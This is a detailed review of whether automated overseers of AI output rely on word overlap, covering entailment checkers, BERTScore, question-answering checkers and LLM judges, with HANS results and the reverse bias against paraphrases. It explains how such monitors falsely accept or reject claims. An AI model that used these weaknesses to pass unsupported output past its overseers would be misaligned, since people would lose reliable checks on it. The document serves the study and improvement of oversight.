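# Do automated overseers rely on surface overlap, and do they fail as model outputs drift from their sources?

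## What does an automated overseer check, and how is closeness to the source measured?

An automated overseer is a program that scores or approves the output of an AI model. Language models summarise news articles, answer questions from company documents and report on long files. They produce far more output than people can check by hand, so developers give part of the checking to other programs. Developers use the scores to compare models, to filter out bad answers before a user sees them, and sometimes as the reward when they train a model.

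Each overseer discussed here receives a model's output and its source, meaning the document or passages the output should rest on, and decides whether the source supports the output's claims. This check is needed because models often add or distort information. *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization* (Kryściński, McCann and colleagues, 2019) cites studies in which up to 30% of summaries from models of that time contained factual inconsistencies.

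Researchers have long suspected that some overseers judge support partly by looking for words that the output shares with its source. In *The Factual Inconsistency Problem in Abstractive Text Summarization*, for example, Huang, Feng and colleagues (2021) attributed the poor performance of one family of checkers partly to a tendency to rely on word overlap. If they are right, such overseers will become less reliable as models paraphrase, condense and reason further from their sources. Testing this requires a clear definition of support and a measure of shared wording.

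### Support and truth

In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) say that a passage P supports a statement s if an ordinary reader would agree to the sentence "According to P, s". Their example is a paragraph that says George Harrison was born on 25 February 1943 and released his first solo album in November 1968. A reader can agree that, according to the paragraph, Harrison was 25 when the album came out, because his age follows from the two dates even though the paragraph never states it. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) also count paraphrases, and anything a reader can infer from the document, as supported.

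Whether a source supports a claim is separate from whether the claim is true. *FaithBench* (2024), a collection of summaries for testing checkers, gives the example of a passage that says water has a smell. An output that calls water odorless is then unsupported, although it is true. An output that repeats a source's mistake is supported but false. Correct facts added from background knowledge are also unsupported if the document lacks them, and *SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021) classes such additions as accurate but inconsistent.

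To measure how often summaries are true but unsupported by their source, Maynez and colleagues had annotators judge one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles from XSum, a dataset whose summaries use mostly new wording. For the best of the four models they assessed, 26.9% of summaries were fully supported, and another 7.8% were unsupported but true. The BBC journalists' own summaries were no better supported, as 76.9% contained something that the article did not back up. Much of this was presumably correct background, such as the year of an election that the article left undated. An overseer that checked support perfectly would still reject about three quarters of the journalists' summaries.

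Researchers use "factuality" inconsistently. *Hallucinated but Factual!* (2021) uses "factual hallucination" for a true addition that the source does not entail, while the *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) notes that some researchers use "factuality" to mean agreement with the source and others to mean agreement with the world. Some current evaluations score these two kinds of agreement separately. In *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), human raters gave a chatbot that answers students' policy questions an average of 1.63 out of 2 for basing its answers on the retrieved text, but only 1.24 for correctness.

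An overseer of support can go wrong in two ways. A false acceptance passes an unsupported claim, and a false rejection fails a supported one. Each has its own rate:

false acceptance rate = unsupported claims accepted / all unsupported claims

false rejection rate = supported claims rejected / all supported claims

Accuracy can be high even when a program misses every error or rejects every consistent summary. In one of the test sets that Laban and colleagues collected, 90.6% of the summaries are consistent with their documents, so a program that accepted everything would be right about nine times out of ten without catching any errors. In another, only 10.2% are consistent, so a program that rejected everything would be right about as often.

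Counting false rejections also requires reliable labels. In *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026), people reviewed 25 answers that LLM judges seemed to have flagged by mistake, and found no clear false alarms. In 22 cases the judge had found a real error that the label did not cover, in two the label was wrong, and one remained unclear.

### How the main kinds of overseer work

The simplest overseers count shared words. The best-known score of this type comes from Lin's *ROUGE* (2004). It takes the n-grams (runs of n consecutive words) in a summary written by a person and reports the share that a machine's summary also contains:

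ROUGE-N = n-grams in the reference that the machine summary matches / all n-grams in the reference

Lin designed ROUGE to compare summaries with other summaries, but later researchers used it to compare summaries with their sources. *FEQA* (Durmus, He and Diab, 2020) scored each output sentence against every sentence of the document and took the average. Counting n-grams misses a good deal of meaning, as Lin's own example shows. Against the reference "police killed the gunman", the sentences "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police" get the same ROUGE-2 score, because each shares one pair of adjacent words with it. ROUGE-L, which looks for the longest sequence of shared words in the same order, scores them 0.75 and 0.5 respectively.

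Embedding similarity replaces exact matches with approximate ones. A language model turns each word into a vector, a list of numbers that depends on the word's context, and words with similar uses get similar vectors. The standard version comes from Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*. For each word in the output it finds the most similar word in the comparison text, then averages:

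precision = (1 / number of output words) × Σ over output words of the highest cosine similarity to any word in the comparison text

BERTScore's advantage over word matching is easiest to see with paraphrases. Given the reference "people like foreign cars", two common word-matching scores rate "people like visiting places abroad" above "consumers prefer imported cars", which has the right meaning. Zhang and colleagues also tested pairs of questions where swapping words changes the meaning, as when a flight from New York to Florida becomes one from Florida to New York. They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a true paraphrase scores higher than a false one, where 0.5 is guessing. ROUGE-L fell from 0.74 on ordinary pairs to 0.54 on the swapped ones, while BERTScore fell only from 0.76 to 0.69. But BERTScore still measures similarity, and a sentence can be similar to its source without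 being supported by it.

Entailment models are designed to measure support directly. They are trained on large collections of labelled sentence pairs to recognise entailment, the relation in which the truth of one text, the premise, makes another, the hypothesis, true. Laban and colleagues found that such models do badly when they receive a whole document at once, so they compare each document sentence with each summary sentence, keep the highest entailment score for each summary sentence, and average those scores. In their worked example, the three summary sentences have best scores of 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04. The third sentence, which nothing in the document supports, lowers the average to 0.67. The same kind of model put the probability of entailment at 0.91 when it received the full document and the full summary at once.

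Question-answering checkers compare an output with its source indirectly. The one that Durmus and colleagues built hides a name or phrase in an output sentence, generates a question that the hidden phrase answers, and has a second model answer the question from the source. If the output says "Dean Marney and Steven Reid could return" and the second model answers "Ross Wallace" where the output has Marney, the answers don't match and the score drops. However, the method compares answers by counting the words they share. Durmus and colleagues checked 100 question-answer pairs by hand and found that in the more reworded outputs the method marked down correct answers for their phrasing, such as "Donald Trump" against "the President of the United States Donald Trump". They put the rate of this problem at 16%.

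A fine-tuned checker is a language model with extra training on this one task. Labelled examples are expensive, so Kryściński and colleagues generated their own. They used sentences from news articles as supported examples, along with paraphrases made by translating those sentences into another language and back. For unsupported examples, they swapped names, numbers or pronouns, or inserted a "not". These false claims keep nearly all the words of the source, which should make a checker less likely to rely on overlap alone. But the supported examples stay close to single source sentences, so the training data includes few claims that condense several. Small checkers of this general type are still in use. *MuninAI* (2026), a system for research groups that want to keep their data in-house, runs one called MiniCheck on each claim in an answer. MiniCheck's AUROC was 0.95 on human-labelled answers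 to questions, but 0.71 and 0.72 on the two other kinds of text in the same collection.

The most recent kind is the LLM judge, a general language model with a prompt that asks it to evaluate an output. A common recipe, which *HalluScan* (2026) sets out, has the judge split the response into separate claims and decide on each:

faithfulness = claims the judge finds supported / all claims in the response

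That study prompts the judge to assess claims against both the context it is given and general knowledge, which conflates whether a claim is supported with whether it is true. A judge following this prompt could pass the claim about odorless water. Error rates also vary by model. *Averaging Bias* (2026) compared judges with manual labels on 492 summary sentences. Qwen3-32B disagreed with the annotator on 10% to 14% of sentences, depending on the benchmark, and the smaller Llama-3.1-8B disagreed on as many as 29%.

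### Measuring closeness to the source

The measures of closeness all compare two lists of words, the source A and the output S, with |A| and |S| for their lengths. The plainest one is the share of words copied:

share of words copied = words in S that also occur in A / |S|

Its mirror image is the share of new n-grams, which *SummEval* (2020), a re-evaluation of summary metrics, uses as its novelty score:

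share of new n-grams = n-grams in S that do not occur in A / all n-grams in S

The share of n-grams that count as new depends heavily on n. Durmus and colleagues measured this share in the human-written summaries of two standard datasets. In CNN/DailyMail, where the summaries are bullet points that stay close to the article, 12% of single words, 51% of word pairs and 71% of word triples were new. For XSum, the figures were 39%, 85% and 96%. A summary can therefore take most of its words from the source but combine them differently.

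To capture arrangement as well as vocabulary, Grusky, Naaman and Artzi (2018), in *NEWSROOM*, break an output into extractive fragments. Their procedure starts at the first word of the output and marks the longest run of words from there that also appears somewhere in the source. It jumps to the end of that run and repeats. A word that does not occur in the source at all counts as new, and the procedure moves on by one. With F as the set of fragments and |f| as the length of a fragment in words, two measures follow:

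coverage = (1 / |S|) × Σ |f|, over all fragments f in F

density = (1 / |S|) × Σ |f|², over all fragments f in F

Coverage is the proportion of the output that lies inside some fragment. Since a fragment can be a single word, coverage normally equals the share of words copied. Density is the average length of the fragment each word belongs to, with new words counting as zero, so it rises steeply when the output contains long copied passages. A ten-word output with one three-word fragment and one four-word fragment has a coverage of 0.7 and a density of (9 + 16) / 10 = 2.5. Grusky and colleagues add density because a writer can rearrange source words to convey ideas that are not in the article, and coverage alone would not show this.

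Their last measure is the compression ratio, |A| / |S|, the number of source words per word of output. It measures how much an output leaves out, but doesn't directly measure whether the remaining words are copied.

### One fact in five sentences

Take this invented passage of 32 words:

> Ostley Bridge opened in May 1931. Engineers closed it in June 1968 because divers found cracks in two piers. The town council paid for repairs, and traffic returned three years later.

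The table below lists four ways of describing the bridge's closure that the passage supports, and a fifth sentence that the passage does not support. The counts ignore capitals and punctuation and treat "cracks" and "cracked" as different words.

| Version | Sentence | Supported? | Words copied | New word pairs | Density | Compression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | Engineers closed the bridge in June 1968 because divers found cracks in two piers. | Yes | 14 of 14 (100%) | 0 of 13 (0%) | 14.0 | 2.3 |
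| Paraphrase | Fractures that a diving team had spotted on a pair of supports led engineers to shut the crossing midway through 1968. | Yes | 3 of 21 (14%) | 20 of 20 (100%) | 0.1 | 1.5 |
| Condensation | Cracked piers shut the bridge in 1968. | Yes | 5 of 7 (71%) | 4 of 6 (67%) | 1.6 | 4.6 |
| Inference | The crossing was 37 years old when damage shut it. | Yes | 2 of 10 (20%) | 9 of 9 (100%) | 0.2 | 3.2 |
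| Swapped roles | Divers closed the bridge in June 1968 because engineers found cracks in two piers. | No | 14 of 14 (100%) | 3 of 13 (23%) | 5.4 | 2.3 |

The sentence with the swapped roles uses the same words as the copy. An overseer that accepted any sentence with at least half its words from the source would wrongly accept it and wrongly reject the paraphrase and the inference, making three errors in five sentences. Changing the threshold would not exclude the false sentence, because it already has the highest possible share of copied words. Density and new word pairs rank the copy above the false sentence, but any cutoff on either measure strict enough to reject the false sentence also rejects the other three supported sentences. One of the two words the inference shares with the source, "years", comes from the sentence about traffic returning, which has nothing to do with the bridge's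 age.

These examples were chosen to show that a sentence can overlap heavily with its source without being supported by it, or be supported with little overlap. They don't show how often either happens in practice.

### Three explanations for lower scores

An overseer might give lower scores, or agree less with people, when outputs are more heavily reworded. There are at least three possible explanations for this, and they are easy to confuse.

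One is that the overseer uses overlap as a cue. Its verdict on the bridge would then differ between the copy and the paraphrase even though the facts are the same. This is called overlap dependence. Durmus and colleagues suspected it in entailment models, citing HANS, a test set built to expose the shortcut. The same assumption appears in *Thomson* (2026), a report on a new language model, which describes XSum summaries as a test in which surface overlap is a weaker cue and the judgement has to rest on entailment.

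Reworded claims may also be harder for any reader to check, human or machine. Matching "a pair of supports" to "two piers" takes a step that an exact match doesn't. People seem to find this harder too. Durmus and colleagues had annotators judge sentences from the same model designs trained on CNN/DailyMail and on XSum, after removing sentences that were straight copies. For a design called BERTSUM, an average of 95% of annotators agreed with the majority verdict on CNN/DailyMail sentences, compared with 70% on XSum sentences. For an older design with a built-in copying mechanism, the drop was smaller, from 77% to 72%.

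Another possible explanation is that reworded claims are wrong more often, since models make more mistakes in text they compose than in text they copy. The same annotations support this explanation. The average share of annotators who called a sentence faithful fell from 95% on CNN/DailyMail to 61% on XSum for BERTSUM, and from 70% to 40% for the older design, so an overseer would have been right to give the XSum outputs lower scores. Some tools go further and treat new wording itself as a warning sign. *Abstractiveness Metrics for Evaluating Text Summarization* (Katwe, Balabantaray and Vittala, 2026) labels a summary a high hallucination risk when its novelty in word pairs, by its own formula, is more than double that of the human-written summary. This flagged 22 of 50 CNN/DailyMail summaries from one model. The label may be a sensible way to choose which summaries a person should check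 first, but as a test of whether the source supports a claim, it would reject the paraphrase of the bridge's closure.

We cannot tell from the annotation figures how much each explanation contributes. Agreement is bound to be high when nearly every sentence is plainly supported, so part of its fall on XSum may come from the extra errors. But the explanations predict different results. If reworded claims are only wrong more often, the effect should vanish when researchers change the wording but keep the facts the same. If reworded claims are harder for everyone to check, people should make more mistakes on them too, and there is no particular reason to expect the overseer to accept the sentence about the divers. If the overseer relies on overlap, its false rejections should be concentrated among supported claims in new words, and its false acceptances among unsupported claims in the source's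 own words.

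## Do entailment models decide by shared words?

Much of the evidence on reliance on word overlap comes from tests of entailment models, which are at the core of many summary checkers. The premise and hypothesis in these tests are usually single sentences, so researchers can control the wording exactly and write thousands of cases like the false sentence about the divers and the engineers, which uses only words from its source.

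The best-known collection of such cases is HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems, where NLI stands for natural language inference, the field's name for the entailment task). McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) introduced it in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*. They suspected that entailment models follow three simple rules, or heuristics:

| Heuristic | Rule | A pair it gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | A premise entails any sentence made of its own words | "The doctor was paid by the actor" / "The doctor paid the actor" |
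| Subsequence | A premise entails any unbroken run of its words | "The doctor near the actor danced" / "The actor danced" |
| Constituent | A premise entails any complete grammatical unit inside it | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" / "The artist slept" |

Each rule is a special case of the one above it. All three often give the right answer, so ordinary tests don't expose them. For example, "The judge was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the judge", and a model that only compared the words would get that pair right.

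For each heuristic, McCoy and colleagues wrote five sentence templates where the heuristic gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one. They generated 1,000 pairs from each template, or 10,000 per heuristic. A model that followed the heuristic would score 100% on the first five templates and 0% on the other five. They chose nouns and verbs that fit together in any order, so a model could not reject a sentence as absurd, as it might with "The book read the student".

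They tested four models, all trained on MNLI, a collection of 392,702 labelled sentence pairs from several genres. The Decomposable Attention model matches words between the two sentences and ignores word order. ESIM processes the words in sequence, and SPINN builds up each sentence from its grammatical structure. BERT, which was among the best entailment models of the time, was trained on a large amount of unlabelled text before MNLI.

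All four did well on MNLI's own test set and almost perfectly on the half of HANS where the premise entails the hypothesis. On the other half, where guessing would give 50%, most scores were below 10%. BERT got 39% of the conjunction pairs right, such as "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" with "The actor saw the doctor". On pairs that swap subject and object, such as "The judge called the lawyer" with "The lawyer called the judge", it got 0% right, which is a false acceptance rate of 100%.

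HANS is also harder than MNLI for people. Crowd workers averaged 76% on a sample of HANS, compared with 92% on MNLI in an earlier study. Three linguists averaged 97% on the HANS sample. But the crowd workers did about equally well on entailed pairs (75%) and non-entailed pairs (77%), while the models' errors were almost all on non-entailed pairs, so difficulty alone can't explain the models' errors.

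### Why models learn the shortcut

The MNLI training data rewards models for deciding by shared words. McCoy and colleagues searched it for pairs where every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise. They found 2,158 pairs labeled entailment and 261 with another label, so a model that always answered "entailment" for such pairs would be right 89% of the time.

In 133 of the 261 exceptions, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis drops, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model can handle these by learning a second rule about negation while keeping the shared-words rule. That leaves 128 pairs, in a training set of nearly 400,000, from which it could learn that word order and grammar matter.

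More recent datasets contain the same cue. In *SEA-NLI* (2026), a set of entailment problems about Southeast Asian cultures, entailed pairs have an average overlap of 0.41, compared with 0.34 for contradictions and 0.30 for neutral pairs. Guessing from overlap alone gave the correct label out of three for 57% of pairs before filtering and 40% of pairs in the final hard set. Careful filtering can weaken the cue but probably can't remove it from natural text, because a sentence that follows from another is usually about the same things.

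The models' design seems to matter less than their training data. Earlier work had shown that BERT can match verbs to their subjects, which requires telling subjects from objects, so it probably had the knowledge it needed for the swapped pairs. But training on MNLI rarely required that knowledge. To test this explanation, McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 examples built like those in HANS to the training data. The retrained models did very well on HANS, except that the Decomposable Attention model still failed where the answer depended on word order. BERT scored 84.4% on MNLI, compared with 84.1% before.

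A model could get this result by memorising the templates. When McCoy and colleagues left some templates out of the added data, BERT handled some new cases well, such as sentences that begin with "certainly" or "probably". However, it scored 0% on entailed passives when the training data included only non-entailed ones. It had apparently replaced its old shortcut with a new one, treating passive premises as a sign of "not entailed".

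### Bigger models, longer training and luck

The 2019 results came from models that were small even by the standards of a year or two later. Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar (2022), in *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training*, tested whether the shortcut survives in larger models and after more training. They summarised each model's reliance on it in a single number:

HEUR = accuracy where the heuristic gives the right answer − accuracy where it gives the wrong answer

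A model that always follows the heuristic has a HEUR of 100, and one that does equally well on both halves has a HEUR of 0. The table shows Bandel and colleagues' results for the lexical overlap part of HANS. RoBERTa is a later variant of BERT, and a "pass" is one run through the MNLI training data. All figures except the number of passes are percentages or percentage points. Bandel and colleagues print the last HEUR as 4.2, but their two accuracies give 7.2.

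| Model | Passes | MNLI accuracy | HANS, entailed | HANS, not entailed | HEUR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 1 | 83.8 | 97.3 | 3.6 | 93.7 |
| BERT-base | 6 | 84.5 | 62.0 | 43.5 | 18.5 |
| BERT-large | 1 | 84.9 | 91.1 | 27.6 | 63.5 |
| BERT-large | 6 | 85.8 | 82.6 | 68.0 | 14.6 |
| RoBERTa-base | 1 | 85.9 | 99.4 | 9.7 | 89.7 |
| RoBERTa-base | 6 | 87.1 | 98.0 | 76.8 | 21.2 |
| RoBERTa-large | 1 | 87.8 | 99.8 | 81.4 | 18.4 |
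| RoBERTa-large | 6 | 89.3 | 99.6 | 92.4 | 7.2 |

HEUR falls by more than 86 points from the first row to the last, while MNLI accuracy rises by less than six. Someone choosing a model by its MNLI accuracy would see little of this difference. Entailment models don't have to rely on overlap. RoBERTa-large, in the last row, learned from the same MNLI data as the others, without any HANS-like examples, and still recognised 92.4% of the non-entailed pairs.

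A low HEUR does not always mean that a model is accurate. BERT-base scores 18.5 after six passes and RoBERTa-large scores 18.4 after one, but averaged over the two halves, RoBERTa-large is right 90.6% of the time and BERT-base only 52.8%, barely better than guessing. Much of BERT-base's improvement in HEUR comes from rejecting more of the pairs that really are entailed. Because HEUR is a single difference between two accuracies, it doesn't show that BERT-base made fewer false acceptances but more false rejections.

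The improvement didn't carry over to every task. Bandel and colleagues also trained models to recognise paraphrases and tested them on PAWS, a set of sentence pairs that share nearly all their words, many of them made by swapping words. One false paraphrase pairs "Can a bad person become good?" with "Can a good person become bad?" RoBERTa-large, whose HEUR on HANS was 7.2 after six passes, had a HEUR of 70.9 on PAWS after equally long training. The best result came from ELECTRA-large, which correctly classified 93.7% of the true paraphrases but only 42.0% of the false ones, for a HEUR of 51.7. The same pretrained model can therefore rely heavily on overlap in one task and hardly at all in another, depending on what it learns in fine-tuning.

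Whether a model relies on shared words also depends partly on chance. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained BERT on MNLI 100 times, changing only the order of the examples and the starting weights of the final layer. Accuracy on MNLI stayed between 83.6% and 84.8%. Accuracy on the non-entailed lexical-overlap pairs, the most variable part of HANS, ranged from 5% to 55%. It ranged from 0% to 66% on subject–object swaps, averaging 19%, so the 0% in the original study was at the bottom of the range.

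None of the 100 runs got more than 14% of the non-entailed subsequence pairs right, so luck does not explain the main finding. But luck does complicate any claim about a particular checker, because a team that trains the same checker twice could get two overseers with equal test scores and very different false acceptance rates.

These models are now mostly of historical interest, but models like BERT still have the weakness. In *UNMASK* (2026), BERT with ordinary training scored 9.5%, 1.4% and 5.3% on the non-entailed pairs for the three heuristics. The most successful method for removing the bias without harming accuracy on entailed pairs raised those scores to 55.5%, 19.3% and 34.7%, the last two of which are still worse than guessing.

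### What happens at low overlap

Every hypothesis in HANS consists entirely of words from its premise. A low score on the non-entailed half is therefore evidence that a model accepts unsupported claims when all their words appear in the source. Neither a low nor a high score shows how the model judges reworded claims, and a model that passes HANS could still reject all of them. If anything, the error that HANS exposes should become rarer as outputs drift from their sources, because fewer unsupported claims will use only the source's words.

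Rajaee, Yaghoobzadeh and Pilehvar (2022) provide the missing evidence in *Looking at the Overlooked*. They trained BERT and RoBERTa on MNLI and tested them on SNLI, another large set of sentence pairs. They sorted the SNLI pairs by the share of the hypothesis's words that also occur in the premise. The next table shows the false rejection and false acceptance rates calculated from the models' accuracies.

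| Share of words from the premise | BERT, false rejections | BERT, false acceptances | RoBERTa, false rejections | RoBERTa, false acceptances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.3% | 86.7% | 0.3% | 82.4% |
| 80% to under 100% | 7.1% | 17.0% | 4.1% | 7.3% |
| 60% to under 80% | 14.8% | 13.8% | 8.5% | 15.5% |
| 40% to under 60% | 25.8% | 8.1% | 14.2% | 9.8% |
| 20% to under 40% | 35.5% | 4.9% | 21.5% | 6.2% |
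| Above 0 to under 20% | 44.5% | 3.3% | 31.4% | 4.0% |
| None | 38.4% | 4.8% | 22.8% | 6.4% |

The HANS problem appears only in the top row. Once even a few words of the hypothesis are new, false acceptances drop from more than 80% to 17% or less. False rejections rise steadily as overlap falls, which Rajaee and colleagues call the reverse bias. At the low end, BERT rejected almost half of the entailed pairs, such as one that turns "young people" playing poker at a table into "youthful human beings" gathered around "a flat surface". The reverse bias covers a much wider range of overlap than the bias HANS tests, and is the one that matters for drift.

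It is less clear how much of this pattern comes from reliance on overlap itself, because the rows contain different sentences, and differences in difficulty could produce part of it. When a pair has few words in common, entailment may be harder for any reader to recognise. Non-entailment may be easier, since many of these pairs are about unrelated things. One pairs a woman sitting in a tree with a woman beating eggs for breakfast. Rajaee and colleagues also warn that SNLI contains some wrong labels, especially among its less typical pairs.

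Whatever the cause, the results matter in practice. Rajaee and colleagues tried three training methods meant to reduce reliance on overlap. In one, a small model first learns the superficial cues so that the main model can learn the rest. This raised BERT's accuracy on the non-entailed half of HANS from 29.3% to 62.2%, but lowered it on the entailed half from 98.5% to 71.6%. None of the three methods changed the models' performance much at low overlap. A developer who treats a better HANS score as proof that a checker can handle paraphrases could be badly mistaken.

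Rajaee and colleagues also looked for the origin of the bias towards entailment at high overlap. They first gave BERT the task as a fill-in-the-blank question, without training it on entailment, and it scored 57.5% on the entailed half of HANS and 53.1% on the non-entailed half. After training on a few dozen examples, it scored 98.3% and 3.3%. This suggests that the bias comes from fine-tuning. However, BERT was close to guessing on both halves before fine-tuning, so it had little ability for a bias to distort.

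### Large language models on the same tests

General language models can judge entailment from a prompt, without fine-tuning on MNLI. Early results on HANS were poor. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) describes a model with 530 billion parameters that scored 51.6% with no solved examples in its prompt. Its score rose to 60.0% and then 73.2% as the developers added examples.

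In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) found the same pattern in Llama 3.1 and Mistral models, which did badly without examples, much better with even one, and better again at larger sizes. They tested base models, which are not trained to follow instructions, so some of the failures without examples may reflect confusion about the task. They also searched for HANS items in the pretraining data of two similar models and found few or none, so memorised answers are an unlikely explanation for the good scores.

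Newer models that do follow instructions have not solved HANS either. In *Large Language Models Are Still Misled by Simple Bias Ensembles* (Sun, Kan and colleagues, 2025), Qwen3-235B scored 76.2% without examples in the prompt and 79.8% with three. Gemma3-27B scored 73.7% and 76.5%, and Llama3.1-8B scored 65.5% and 69.9%. The much smaller RoBERTa-base averaged 73.3% in the experiments by Rajaee and colleagues. The one-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 scored 52.3%, about the level of guessing, in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026).

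These overall scores don't show how much a model relies on overlap. A model with 76.2% accuracy could score 76.2% on both halves, for a HEUR of 0, or 100% on one and 52.4% on the other, for a HEUR of 47.6. We need the accuracy on each half to tell a model that uses the shortcut from one that makes ordinary mistakes.

Sun and colleagues provide more direct evidence for GPT-5.1, a model from November 2025. They selected 3,000 MNLI pairs whose premise and hypothesis were very similar by BERTScore, and another 3,000 whose premise and hypothesis were dissimilar. Each set had equal numbers of the three labels, so an accurate model would answer "entailment" for a third of the pairs in both. GPT-5.1 gave that answer for 40.7% of the similar pairs and 24.7% of the dissimilar ones. When Sun and colleagues sorted pairs by shared words, the model again leaned towards "entailment" at high overlap, and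 towards "neutral" at low overlap.

A fairly recent model showed both the HANS bias and the reverse bias, but mildly. BERT accepted most false claims at full overlap, while this model's share of "entailment" answers was off by seven to nine percentage points. The labels may account for some of that gap. When Madaan and colleagues examined 40 of the largest Llama model's supposed errors on MNLI, they found some ambiguity in every one. A model that was stricter than the annotators would answer "entailment" less often, which could explain the results on dissimilar pairs but not the extra "entailment" answers on similar ones.

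Sun and colleagues also built a harder test in which every item combines high overlap with four other cues that favour "entailment": the hypothesis is short, is similar in meaning to the premise, contains a word such as "might", and refers to someone in a male-dominated job as "he". Claude Opus 4.7 did best, with 61.1% correct, or 63.4% when it reasoned before answering. GPT-5.1 scored 55.8% without reasoning and 57.1% with it. These scores are low for such capable models, but they are weak evidence about overlap in particular, because every item contains all five cues and the "neutral" items depend on a fine point about gender. If the premise describes a plumber called Morgan without giving a gender, the correct label for a hypothesis about what "he" did is "neutral". Many readers would accept that hypothesis without relying on shared words.

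### Metaphors and common verbs

Another way to test for overlap dependence is to reword existing test items. In *Metaphor and Large Language Models*, Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri (2025) took five sets of entailment problems containing metaphors and had a language model rewrite the metaphorical sentences literally. In most of the sets, the problem writers had made each hypothesis by changing a few words of the premise, so the rewriting reduced overlap considerably. In one set, IMPLI, the average number of character changes needed to turn the premise into the hypothesis rose from 12.4 to 35.2.

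Qwen2.5-72B did worse on all five sets rewritten in literal language, even though literal language ought to be easier. Its accuracy fell from 95.0% to 87.6% on IMPLI and by 0.8 to 6.9 percentage points on the other four. Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri conclude that surface features such as overlap and sentence length affect the models more than metaphor does.

Their results fit that conclusion only in part. On Fig-QA, the largest of the five sets, rewriting also reduced overlap, but the four smallest models all improved, in one case from 70.9% to 78.2%. Some of the answers newly counted as errors were also reasonable. For example, after the rewriting turned a woman who was Chanel's "muse" into one who worked as a model, Qwen2.5-72B answered that the text no longer entailed that she was a muse, but this was marked wrong because the old label had been kept.

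The direction of the errors also matters, because a model that relies on overlap should reject more claims when overlap falls. In two of the four errors that Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri print, the model instead accepted a claim it had correctly rejected before the premise was rewritten. In one, the original premise said that people felt "it" rising, and the model correctly judged that this didn't entail the claim that they felt the carpet rising. When the rewritten premise had them sensing "something increasing in height", the model accepted the claim. Four examples can't establish a trend, but they show why a fall in accuracy isn't enough to demonstrate that a model relies on overlap.

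Models can also use shortcuts that don't involve shared words. In *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference*, Cheng, Wang and Steedman (2025) found that in the four entailment datasets they examined, the hypothesis of an entailed pair tends to have a more common verb than the premise, while non-entailed pairs tend to show the reverse. This makes sense because entailment often runs from the specific to the general, as from "whisper" to "talk", and general words are more common. But a model that relies on this tendency will go wrong when a rare verb follows from a common one, or when a common verb doesn't follow.

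Cheng and colleagues divided a test set into pairs that fit the pattern and pairs that go against it. They scored four models on how well they separated entailed from non-entailed pairs, using the area under a curve (higher is better). All four scored 8 to 14 points lower on the pairs that go against the pattern. Fine-tuning the models on examples of entailment widened the gap to between 16 and 25 points. Mistral-7B's score rose from 65.3 to 83.6 on pairs that fit the pattern, but only from 57.2 to 58.8 on the others. Most of the apparent improvement in judging entailment came from better use of the pattern.

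## Do checkers agree less with people when summaries are reworded more?

Researchers usually test a checker by asking annotators which model-written summaries the source supports, then measuring how well the checker's verdicts agree with theirs. This is known as meta-evaluation. Unlike the sentence pairs in HANS, these summaries are the kind of text that overseers deal with in practice. The drawback is that they differ from one another in many ways at once.

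Some studies report the correlation between a checker's scores and people's judgements, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Others turn the scores into yes-or-no verdicts and report balanced accuracy, which gives the two kinds of error equal weight:

balanced accuracy = 1 − (false acceptance rate + false rejection rate) / 2

Guessing scores 50%. So does accepting everything, however rare the errors are.

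Most comparisons use CNN/DailyMail and XSum. Summaries are reworded more on XSum, and the difference is even larger for models' summaries than for people's. In the model outputs that Durmus and colleagues examined, 3% to 15% of word pairs on CNN/DailyMail did not appear in the source, compared with 74% to 81% on XSum. If rewording undermines checkers, they should agree with people less on XSum. Early studies found that many did, but on the output of newer summarisers the difference in agreement disappears or reverses.

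### Early evidence of a drop

Durmus and colleagues compared several automatic scores with human judgements of 748 sentences from CNN/DailyMail summaries and 286 from XSum summaries. Word overlap with the source, measured by ROUGE-1, had a correlation of 0.12 with the judgements on CNN/DailyMail and −0.03 on XSum. BERTScore, which compares words by meaning, had correlations of 0.11 and 0.10. BERTScore did better on XSum only because the correlation for word overlap fell, and both correlations were weak on both datasets. With 286 sentences, the margin of error is about 0.12 either way, so neither XSum correlation is clearly different from zero.

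The entailment model in the same comparison scored only 0.03 on CNN/DailyMail, so it had little agreement with people to lose on XSum, where it scored −0.06. One of its errors doesn't fit well with the suspected reliance on shared words. The model gave a 73% entailment score to a claim that inspectors had rated a hospital ward in Wrexham "inadequate", although the claim shares only the words "hospital" and "Wrexham" with the source sentence printed beside it.

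*Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK* (Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov, 2021) is a larger study. Its dataset, FRANK, contains 1,250 summaries from five CNN/DailyMail models and 1,000 from four XSum models. Three annotators judged each sentence and sorted the errors into seven types. The examples below refer to an article about the first Ebola vaccine, which the US drug regulator, the FDA, approved in 2019.

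| Error type | What is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Predicate | The verb or relation | "The Ebola vaccine was rejected by the FDA in 2019" |
| Entity | Who or what took part | "The COVID-19 vaccine was approved by the FDA in 2019" |
| Circumstance | Time, place or manner | "The first vaccine for Ebola was approved by the FDA in 2014" |
| Coreference | What a pronoun refers to | "They say a vaccine for COVID-19 is unlikely", with nobody for "they" to refer to |
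| Discourse link | The order or cause that connects statements | Scientists run the trials first and sequence the virus's DNA afterwards |
| Out of article | Information that the article lacks | "China has already started clinical trials of the COVID-19 vaccine" |
| Grammar | Wording too broken to have a clear meaning | "The Ebola vaccine accepted have already started" |

Swapped roles, as in the false sentence about the divers and the engineers, count as an entity error.

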